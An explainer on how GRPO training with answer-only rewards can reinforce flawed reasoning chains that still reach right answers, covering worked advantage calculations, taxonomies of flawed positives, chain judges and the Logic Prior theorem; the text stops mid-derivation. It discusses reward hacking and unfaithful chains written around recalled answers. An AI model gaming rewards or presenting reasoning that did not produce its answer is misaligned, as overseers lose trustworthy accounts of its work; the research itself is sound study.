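# When reinforcement learning on final answers rewards flawed reasoning: the logic-prior assumption in GRPO and how it fails

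## How GRPO rewards a chain of reasoning it never reads

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method used mostly to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to one problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring solutions more likely and the rest less likely. In the most common setup, the score depends almost entirely on the final answer. The reasoning before the answer can run to thousands of words without affecting the score, but the training update changes the probability of every word of it.

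When GRPO rewards only final answers, a solution that contains a mistake partway through but still reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a correct one. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, mostly because they disagree about how often flawed reasoning reaches right answers compared with sound reasoning.

### From pretraining to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities initially come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning models, reports that their base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A substantial part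 of that text is mathematics and code, so the model can produce plausible attempts at a problem before any reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning then uses those attempts, both good and bad, to train the model further.

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought (or chain), and then states a final answer. DeepSeek prompted its model to put the chain inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so that a program could tell them apart. Because the software draws each token at random, sixteen runs on the same question will usually give sixteen different chains, and often several different answers. The model can use the chain when it writes the answer, but nothing in the procedure forces the answer to follow from the steps.

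A chain is sound if its steps are accurate and sufficient to establish the answer. A flawed positive is a response with the right final answer but at least one invalid or false step in its chain.

### A reward for the answer alone

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually scored responses with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for post-training (the training that follows pretraining), replaced the reward model with a function that checks the response, and named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The function returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For a mathematics problem, it extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases.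 *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) describes RLVR as a standard part of post-training.

Let $y_i$ be a response, made up of a chain $c_i$ and an answer $a_i$. The reward, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, define it, comes to

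$$R(y_i) = V(a_i)$$

where $V(a_i)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The chain $c_i$ does not appear on the right-hand side, which is what makes this an answer-only reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained without any worked examples, the company added a format reward of equal weight, but that only checked that the chain sat between its tags. DeepSeek left the content of the chain free on purpose. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back from finding better ones.

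### The update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced GRPO. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method at the time, trains a value model alongside the language model to predict how much reward a half-written response will earn. PPO then credits the response for earning more than predicted. But a value model is typically about as large as the language model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question.

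1. For a question $q$, sample a group of $G$ responses. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the original work and 16 for R1-Zero.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each of them 1 or 0.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, $\bar{r}$, from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation, $s$. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

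4. Assign $A_i$ to every token in response $i$, and adjust the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Wen and colleagues write the last step, in simplified form, as a move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y_i$ to question $q$. That probability is a product over all the tokens in the response, so its logarithm is a sum over them, and the same $A_i$ multiplies every term, from the first line of the chain to the last digit of the answer. The full method also limits how far one update can profitably move a token's probability and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Neither of these depends on whether a step in the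 chain is true.

### One group of eight

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets three right. One of the three right answers comes from flawed reasoning, and one of the five wrong answers comes from good reasoning with a slip in the last line.

| Response | Chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | sound | right | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | flawed | right | 1 | +1.29 |
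| 4 | good until a slip in the last line | wrong | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 to 8 | flawed | wrong | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. A right response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

Response 3, the flawed positive, gets the same credit as responses 1 and 2, so a third of the group's total upward push goes to a bad chain. If a grader could read the chain and gave response 3 a zero, the mean would fall to 0.25, the two sound responses would get +1.73 each, and response 3 would get −0.58. The answer-only reward therefore changes the flawed positive's score from negative to positive and reduces the credit for the sound chains.

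GRPO also gives every step within response 3 the same advantage, +1.29, whether the step is false, useful or filler. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that only a few steps in a long mathematical solution tend to determine the answer.

Response 4 has the opposite problem. Its reasoning was good almost to the end, but every line gets −0.77, the same as every line of a response that was nonsense throughout. Wrong responses often begin well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong responses from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also had a model continue from the correct openings of its own failed attempts at 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For 8 of the 30, all 32 original attempts had failed, but at least one of those openings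 led to a right answer within 32 new tries.

Good steps in a failed response are penalized less than they appear to be when successful responses share them. If response 4 begins with the same lines as response 1, those lines get +1.29 from response 1 and −0.77 from response 4, so the net effect is positive, ignoring differences in length. If response 4 took a route that no successful response took, nothing offsets the penalty, and a promising approach becomes less likely because of one arithmetic error.

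When all eight answers in a group are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if half the chains are flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in reward checkers, reports that such groups are common. One variant of GRPO, called DAPO, filters them out. Another, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the example to +0.625 and −0.375. Under either variant, response 3 still ties with responses 1 and 2 because all three receive the same reward, which illustrates Gupta and Joshi's general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

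None of this shows that training as a whole favours bad reasoning. Training uses many thousands of groups, and Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO reinforces sound chains more than flawed ones on average if the sound chains reach the right answer more often.

### Why developers check answers and leave the steps alone

GRPO can also use a process reward, which scores the steps of the chain. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a process reward model, a network that grades individual steps, gives a score at the end of each step. The method normalises those scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. A false step can then lower the advantage of its own tokens even when the final answer is right. Comparing responses within a group is compatible with scoring individual steps, so developers who use an answer-only reward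 do so by choice, mostly for practical reasons.

A program can check a final answer by comparing strings or running tests, but checking the reasoning steps has traditionally required people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found no simple way to automate step-level feedback, so they hired human labellers. The labellers produced about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. R1-Zero's training run, by comparison, used 512 new responses in each of its 10,400 training steps.

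A trained model can do the grading instead, but DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave up on them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the grader also encourages reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task better, and retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing power. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble after splitting chains at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and scoring the pieces with language-model judges, rules and a measure of the model's uncertainty. No combination gave a useful training signal across three model sizes and two datasets, and the scoring schemes that looked plausible for linear algebra did not carry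 over to logic.

Training with a simple reward for correct final answers raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. That is a strong argument for the reward if a developer mainly wants right answers.

Rewarding only the final answer works less well for anyone who needs the reasoning itself. DeepSeek's later paper *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since a model can reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". The researchers were training a model to write proofs, which may have no final number to check, and they ran GRPO with rewards from a trained proof grader.

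### The worry is older than GRPO

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first careful comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, two years before GRPO. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions that were flawed positives, meaning human annotators found at least one wrong step.

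For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they had the model generate 96 solutions per problem, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them, over several rounds. This is simpler than GRPO and doesn't train the model away from wrong responses, but like GRPO it still reinforces solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In some setups, they also trained a reward model on final-answer labels and used it to pick the best of 96 solutions at test time or to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

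| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-answer filter | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final-answer filter | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning against the reward model | reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
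| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against the reward model | reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The two kinds of feedback lead to similar final-answer accuracy but different rates of reasoning error. The best system reduced trace error to 3.4%, from the previous best of 14.0%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

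The second half of that conclusion came from an unexpected result. Their reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions for individual steps matched human judgements of those steps (85% agreement) better than they matched the training labels (77%). The researchers guessed that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. So a signal based on final answers can end up tracking the steps, at least on grade-school problems.

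The trace figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% in the table ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object. The 11.4% ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. The pattern still holds across several pairs of rows, and the individual failures are easy to recognise. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that Tyrion goes out "6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

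Lightman and colleagues took up the question a year later with harder problems and more labels. They compared only reward models and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. This time, step-level feedback produced clearly better reward models. They also trained small reward models on whole-solution labels from either a final-answer check or a large step-grading model. The models trained on final-answer labels did noticeably worse. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the check marking solutions as correct when flawed reasoning reached the right answer.

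Uesato and colleagues noted that a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually makes the final answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers should encourage good reasoning more in mathematics than in other domains.

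## What counts as a flawed chain with a right answer

Flawed positives are the cases in which a wrong step does not spoil the answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, a paper on a training method that penalises flawed positives, give a formal definition. If a chain has steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and ends in the answer $\hat{a}$, and the answer key has $a^*$, the response is a flawed positive when

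$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and at least one step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid}$$

A program can check whether the final answer is right, but a reader has to judge whether the reasoning is flawed. Readers disagree about this because a step can be true but unproved, or false but irrelevant.

### Four borderline chains

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints two solutions to a puzzle about a moving point. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started.

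One model proved that running the process twice returns any point to where it started. Six runs therefore change nothing, so the point that ended at (−7, −1) also started there. The model then checked this by running the process forwards, and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The proof was already complete, so the answer doesn't depend on this mistake, but Mang and colleagues still count the response as a flawed positive because it contains a false step.

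The other model undid each single move as though it were a whole run, so it reversed two runs instead of six. Its answer is right only because two and six are both even, a fact its reasoning never uses. By the formal definition, the two solutions are equally flawed.

Three more cases cause trouble:

- A chain can skip a step that is true and routine, such as going from x² − 5x + 6 = 0 straight to "x is 2 or 3".
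- It can guess. Asked for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6), a model might try x = 1 and y = −1, get 1/4 and declare that the maximum. Wen and colleagues print a response from the model Qwen2.5-32B that does almost exactly this, and 1/4 is right.
- It can notice a true pattern and never prove it, for instance by checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that it is always even.

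These chains pass or fail depending on whether a reader wants them to contain no false statements, to leave nothing out, or only to include the steps the answer depends on.

| Chain | Accurate | Complete | Contains the necessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip after a finished proof | no | yes | yes |
| Routine true step skipped | yes | no | yes |
| Lucky guess | yes | no | no |
| True pattern, never proved | yes | no | no |

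On these four chains, accuracy and completeness give opposite verdicts every time.

Wen and colleagues changed their definition of a correct chain between versions of their paper. The June 2025 version defines it as one that is "logically accurate and complete". The version published at ICLR 2026 defines it as one "expressing necessary and accurate logics that lead to the ground truth", which lets a chain skip routine steps. But they still told the language model that graded their chains to check whether the reasoning is "valid and complete", and listed omission as a type of error. So their measurements use a stricter definition than their theorem does.

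*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is even stricter, requiring every step to follow logically from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps. This rules out the guess and the unproved pattern as well as the slip. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) sorts flaws by whether they are "load-bearing", meaning that the answer depends on them. A chain with only harmless flaws is graded "mostly" valid, while one with a load-bearing flaw counts as wrong. This distinction is probably the most useful one for judging a reward, because it separates the two solutions to the moving-point puzzle.

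Self-correction is another grey area. Reasoning models often write something false and then correct it. Mang and colleagues told their grader to ignore errors that the model later corrects. Ding and colleagues suggest that a response which reaches the right answer only through long stretches of self-correction could also count as a flawed positive.

How we define a flawed chain directly affects the argument over GRPO. Chains with harmless slips nearly always end in right answers. If we count them as flawed, flawed chains look better at reaching right answers than they would if we counted only chains with errors in steps the answer depends on.

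### Six kinds of flaw in one small model

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO instead of GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. They collected four responses to each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had reached right answers. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then read the responses and revised the list, which has six types in its final version.

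| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule | Checks n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes "true for all n" | 21 |
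| Miracle Steps | The right expression appears after steps that do not lead to it | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, then writes x = 73, which is right | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes something unproved that happens to be true of the case in question | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the largest triangle is | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The error does not affect what the question asks for | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

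The counts add up to 131. Elsewhere in the paper, Mang and colleagues report that annotators found 152 flawed positives among 403 right answers from the same model, and they do not explain the difference. By either count, roughly a third of the right answers, or slightly more, came with flawed reasoning.

Some types matter much more than others. A student who forgot to rule out x = 0 would usually lose a mark, while a student whose equation gave −827 and who then wrote 73 as the answer would have no solution at all. Mang and colleagues consider Miracle Steps the most critical type, and suspect that the model often recalls the answer instead of deriving it.

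One response can contain several types of flaw. In one competition problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation for every positive integer n. It tried two pairs that failed. Then it wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which is a Miracle Step. It checked the pair only for n = 1 and declared it a solution, which is overgeneralization. Finally, while arguing that no other pair works, it calculated f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, though this mistake didn't affect the answer.

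### Leading models on 32 selected questions

To see whether stronger models do the same, Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions and had four leading models of 2025 answer each one once. Human annotators read the responses and found flawed positives in 4 of 29 right answers for GPT-5-thinking (14%), 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking (42%) and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%).

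Some of the failures resemble those of the small model. On a question about the 2,023rd row of a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude found that a quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and inferred without proof that it repeats. On a geometry question, none of the models' solutions accounted for the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. The annotators found o4-mini's terse solutions hard to assess, which may have raised its rate.

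These figures apply only to the kind of question Mang and colleagues chose. They kept a question only if the 4B model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and every one of those right answers was a flawed positive. The questions are therefore hard, and each has a known way to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An ordinary set would include many questions without such a shortcut and many easy ones that models solve. The samples are also small, so GPT-5-thinking's 4 of 29 is compatible with a true rate on such questions anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

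In the small models, the share of flawed positives varied widely with the choice of questions. Mang and colleagues had annotators read right answers from the answer-only model and from a second 4B model, trained on a reward for reasoning quality. Across both models, the share was 14% on MATH500, a fairly easy benchmark, and 53% on OlympiadBench.

Deng's results are more extreme. Of 239 right answers from models with at most 7 billion parameters, 96.7% depended on errors in the reasoning. But Deng looked only at AIME problems that some of the models solved at least once in 4,096 attempts and others never did. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about four times in 4,096 attempts. On one of these problems, a trained model was right six times. Right answers that rare are mostly luck, so we should expect a high rate of bad reasoning among them.

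Guo and colleagues applied a stricter definition to two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students read 117 right answers the models gave to competition problems and found sound reasoning in 49.6% of them. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

### The rhombus that became a square

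A problem from AIME 2024 shows how two mistakes can cancel. Four points A, B, C and D lie on the hyperbola

$$\frac{x^2}{20} - \frac{y^2}{24} = 1$$

and form a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The answer is 480.

To derive it, let m be the slope of the diagonal BD. Substituting y = mx into the equation of the hyperbola gives x² = 120/(6 − 5m²) at B and D. Each of these points is half of BD away from the origin, so

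$$BD^2 = \frac{480\,(1 + m^2)}{6 - 5m^2}$$

The diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, so if BD has slope m, the other diagonal has slope −1/m. Both diagonals must meet the hyperbola, so m² must lie strictly between 5/6 and 6/5. BD² increases with m² and would equal 480 at m² = 5/6. As m² approaches 5/6, the other diagonal grows without bound and BD² gets arbitrarily close to 480 without reaching it.

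Wen and colleagues print the solution that Qwen2.5-32B gave before any reinforcement learning. In it, the model concludes that ABCD must be a square because its diagonals bisect each other at right angles, but this is true of every rhombus. With no other error, the model would have reached the wrong answer, 960, since m² = 1 for a square and the formula then gives BD² = 960.

The model then made a second error. It called the diagonal's length a and placed a point of the hyperbola at (a/2, a/2). A corner of the square should be a/2 from the origin, but this point is √2 times as far away. Substituting it into the hyperbola's equation gives a²/20 = 24, so a² = 480. The misplaced point halves the squared length from the square's correct value of 960 to 480, the right answer. The model never considered any rhombus other than its square, although the problem asks about all of them.

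In the terms of Mang and colleagues, this is an unverified assumption rescued by a numerical coincidence.

Another of the printed solutions is to a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon red or blue, in which the model had to count the colourings that meet a certain condition. For two, three and four blue corners it got 20, 40 and 46. The true counts are 28, 56 and 22. All three counts are wrong, but both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is right.

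### Flawed is different from unfaithful

Three wrong counts could add up to the right total by coincidence. Or the model may have learned the answer from its training data and chosen the last count to match. In that case the chain is unfaithful as well as flawed, because the written steps did not produce the answer.

Whether a chain is flawed is independent of whether it is faithful. A reader can identify flaws by checking the mathematics in the text, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

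| | The model used the chain to reach the answer | The model did not use the chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound chain** | A valid derivation that leads the model to its answer | A valid derivation written around an answer the model already had |
| **Flawed chain** | The moving-point solution, if undoing two runs is really how the model got (−7, −1) | x = −827 followed by x = 73, if the model recalled 73 |

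The bottom row uses "if" because readers cannot tell from the text alone which column a response belongs in. Finding out takes an experiment, such as altering the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. A Miracle Step is suspicious because the text before it leads to a different result, but a sound chain that the model never used would look normal.

Researchers don't always distinguish unfaithful reasoning from invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues describe their six types as patterns of unfaithful reasoning, but their annotators judged whether the steps were valid. Wen and colleagues' theorem is also about validity. An answer-only reward gives a correct answer the same score regardless of whether its chain is valid or faithful.

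### Counting flaws with a chain judge

Training studies involve many thousands of chains, too many for people to check, so researchers use a chain judge, a language model that reads the problem and the response and decides whether the reasoning contains errors. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They instructed it to look for omissions and for calculation, logical and conceptual errors, even when the final answer was right, and to finish with "yes" or "no". In the rhombus solution, it identified both the false square and the misplaced point.

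Because the judge sometimes changes its verdict from one reading to the next, Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each chain and combined the votes under three rules. A chain passes under the "any" rule if at least one vote is favourable, under the "majority" rule if two are, and under the "all" rule only if all three are. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes 20% of flawed chains and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones, and that its votes are independent. The rules then give these error rates:

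| Rule | Flawed chains that pass | Sound chains that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Reporting all three rules gives a range instead of a single figure. The range is less reliable than it looks in the table, because the votes aren't independent. The same model with the same instructions tends to make the same mistake all three times, and voting can't correct a consistent bias. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the evaluation with two other judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. These judges passed slightly fewer chains, but they too passed far more after training than before.

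Judges most often err by being too harsh. To test them, Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, a public collection of solutions with labelled errors. They measured recall, the share of truly flawed solutions that a judge flags, and precision, the share of flagged solutions that are truly flawed. Many judges had high recall but low precision because they caught the real errors but also flagged trivial ones, such as a fraction left unsimplified.

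The figures of Mang and colleagues show the same bias in a much stronger judge. They compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with human annotators on 859 right-answer responses, and report its precision of 98.1% as a sign that it rarely flags sound solutions as flawed. However, that figure measures how often the annotators agreed when Gemini called a solution sound. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators found flawed, but also 93 of the 555 that they found sound, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong by the human standard. It put the share of flawed positives in this set at 45%, compared with the annotators' 35%.

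Other judges do worse. Guo and colleagues asked seven models to pick out incorrect solutions in a single reading and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. The scores ranged from 53% for QwQ-32B to 83% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Checking each step separately against a list of error types raised QwQ-32B's score to 74%.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when nearly all the chains are wrong, as they were in Deng's test. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, independently graded the chains behind the 239 right answers and agreed on 228 of them, or 95%. Two judges who each labelled a random 96.7% of the chains wrong would still agree about 94% of the time.

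### CoT-Pass@K

Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses to a question has the right answer. Wen and colleagues noticed that this flatters models that guess, since more attempts mean more chances to be lucky. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if the answer is right and a chain judge passes the reasoning. If G sampled responses include C right answers, and D of those also have sound chains, then

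$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that K responses drawn from the group of G contain no success. The eight responses in the earlier GRPO example had three right answers, two of them with sound chains, so C = 3 and D = 2. Pass@1 is therefore 3/8, or 0.375, and CoT-Pass@1 is 2/8, or 0.25. Pass@4 is 0.93 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.79. Wen and colleagues also report D/C, the share of right answers with sound chains, which they write as P(CC|CA). In this example it is 2/3.

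The two metrics differ most on questions that a model can only answer by guessing. If no right answer has a sound chain, D is zero, so CoT-Pass@K is zero for any K, while Pass@K climbs towards 1 as K grows. Mang and colleagues call the same idea Verified Pass@N and use Gemini as the judge. Their answer-only 4B model had a verified score of 26.7% on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, 31.2 points lower than its score for answers alone.

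CoT-Pass@K depends on the accuracy of its judge, and a large K makes wrongly passing a flawed chain much more serious, because one such mistake is enough to make a question count as solved. Suppose that 1,024 responses to a question include 50 flawed chains that reach the right answer and no sound chains. Even if the judge passes only 0.8% of flawed chains, as in the "all" row above, there is about a one-in-three chance that it passes at least one of the 50. Wen and colleagues inspected by hand the cases with a low but positive Pass@K and a CoT-Pass@K of zero. That check can find sound chains that the judge wrongly rejected, but not flawed ones that it wrongly passed.

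## The logic-prior assumption and the theorem built on it

GRPO can give a flawed chain as much credit as a sound one, as the example of eight responses showed. Wen and colleagues' theorem is about averages over all the sound and all the flawed chains a model might write for a question. Its main assumption, the Logic Prior, is that a sound chain is more likely than a flawed one to end in the right answer. The June 2025 version called this assumption "logical coherence". The newer name fits better because the assumption is about what the model learned in pretraining, and a coherent chain can start from a false belief.

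### The theorem and its proof

Take a single question. The model writes a sound chain with probability $p_c$ and a flawed one otherwise. Its chances of then giving the right answer are

$$\alpha = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{sound chain}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{flawed chain})$$

The theorem assumes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that α is greater than β. It also assumes a large group containing both right and wrong answers, so that the standard deviation isn't zero. Under these conditions, the expected advantage is positive for sound chains and negative for flawed ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound chains more likely in the next round, so that $p_c$ "increases monotonically".

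The proof is short.

1. A sound chain earns 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is α. A flawed chain's average reward is β.
2. The expected reward for the question is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of chain occurs:

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1 - p_c)\,\beta$$

3. In a large group, the mean reward is close to μ and the standard deviation is close to a fixed value σ. A response with reward $r$ therefore has an advantage close to $(r - \mu)/\sigma$.
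4. Averaging over sound chains replaces $r$ with α, and substituting for μ gives

$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1 - p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

5. Averaging over flawed chains replaces $r$ with β, which gives

$$\frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-\,p_c\,(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

Since $p_c$, $1 - p_c$ and σ are all positive, the signs of the two averages depend only on how α compares with β. If α equals β, both averages are zero. If α is smaller, both signs flip and training favours flawed chains.

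Wen and colleagues express σ² as a sum of three terms in $p_c$, α and β. The sum simplifies to μ(1 − μ), because that is the variance of any reward that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same algebra for a different problem, GRPO with an unreliable checker. It shows that good and bad solutions differ in average advantage by J/σ, where J is Youden's J, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. An answer check can be treated as a crude checker of reasoning chains. It passes a fraction α of the sound chains and a fraction β of the flawed ones, so its J is α − β. The Logic Prior therefore amounts to assuming that a correct answer is some evidence of sound reasoning.

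### A hundred responses to one question

Suppose that $p_c$ = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. Then μ = 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, and σ is the square root of 0.42 × 0.58, about 0.49. A right answer gets an advantage of +1.18 and a wrong one gets −0.85. In a typical hundred responses:

| Chain | Right answer (+1.18 each) | Wrong answer (−0.85 each) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (20) | 18 | 2 | +0.97 |
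| Flawed (80) | 24 | 56 | −0.24 |

The theorem holds by a wide margin here. Yet 24 of the 42 rewarded responses (57%) are flawed, and each gets the same +1.18 advantage as the sound ones. The average advantage of flawed responses is negative only because another 56 of them ended in wrong answers.

The theorem describes classes of chains, and single responses often don't follow the pattern of their class. The table has 26 such exceptions among its 100 responses: the 24 flawed positives and the two sound chains with wrong answers. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) measured a related mismatch by having a model write several answers after each chain. On both trajectory prediction and object detection, the advantage of a single answer had the opposite sign to that of its chain in about 25% of cases.

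As in the group of eight, flawed positives also reduce the credit for sound chains. If the flawed positives scored zero, each right answer with sound reasoning would get +2.13 instead of +1.18. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) derives this effect for a group of any size.

The table also suggests a way to test the Logic Prior, because α is greater than β exactly when sound chains make up a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In the table, those shares are 43% (18 of 42) and 3% (2 of 58). To check this for a real model, researchers would have to judge the chains behind wrong answers too. The indicators that Wen and colleagues track during training count sound chains only among right answers, so they don't give α or β.

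### Sorting chains into two classes

The theorem treats every chain as either sound or flawed, but chains with harmless slips or skipped steps are hard to classify. Suppose that 10 of the 24 flawed positives in the example contain only a slip that doesn't affect the answer. If we count those 10 as sound, α rises from 0.90 to 0.93, β falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the average advantage of flawed chains drops from −0.24 to −0.45. Relabeling doesn't change the training run, because GRPO never uses the sound and flawed labels.

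Treating flawed chains as a single class also hides differences between them. A flawed method that succeeds with probability $r$ has an expected advantage of $(r - \mu)/\sigma$, so in the example, training reinforces any flawed method that succeeds more than 42% of the time, even though it penalizes flawed chains on average.

### Why α is usually close to 1

Wen and colleagues define a correct chain as one whose logic leads to the ground truth. Such a chain has in effect already reached the right answer, and the model only has to copy it out, so α is close to 1 almost automatically. A chain that is good until a slip in the last line now counts as flawed instead of sound with a wrong answer, which also makes β slightly lower.

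This makes the Logic Prior look safer than it is. If α is close to 1 by definition, then α > β mostly means that flawed chains sometimes reach a wrong answer. The assumption usually weakens because β rises towards α. With α = 1, β = 0.9 and $p_c$ = 0.2, the average advantages still have the right signs, but they shrink to +0.29 for sound chains and −0.07 for flawed ones, and 78% of rewarded responses are flawed.

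How high can β get? Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split a model's success rate on a question into two parts:

$$p_q = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g$$

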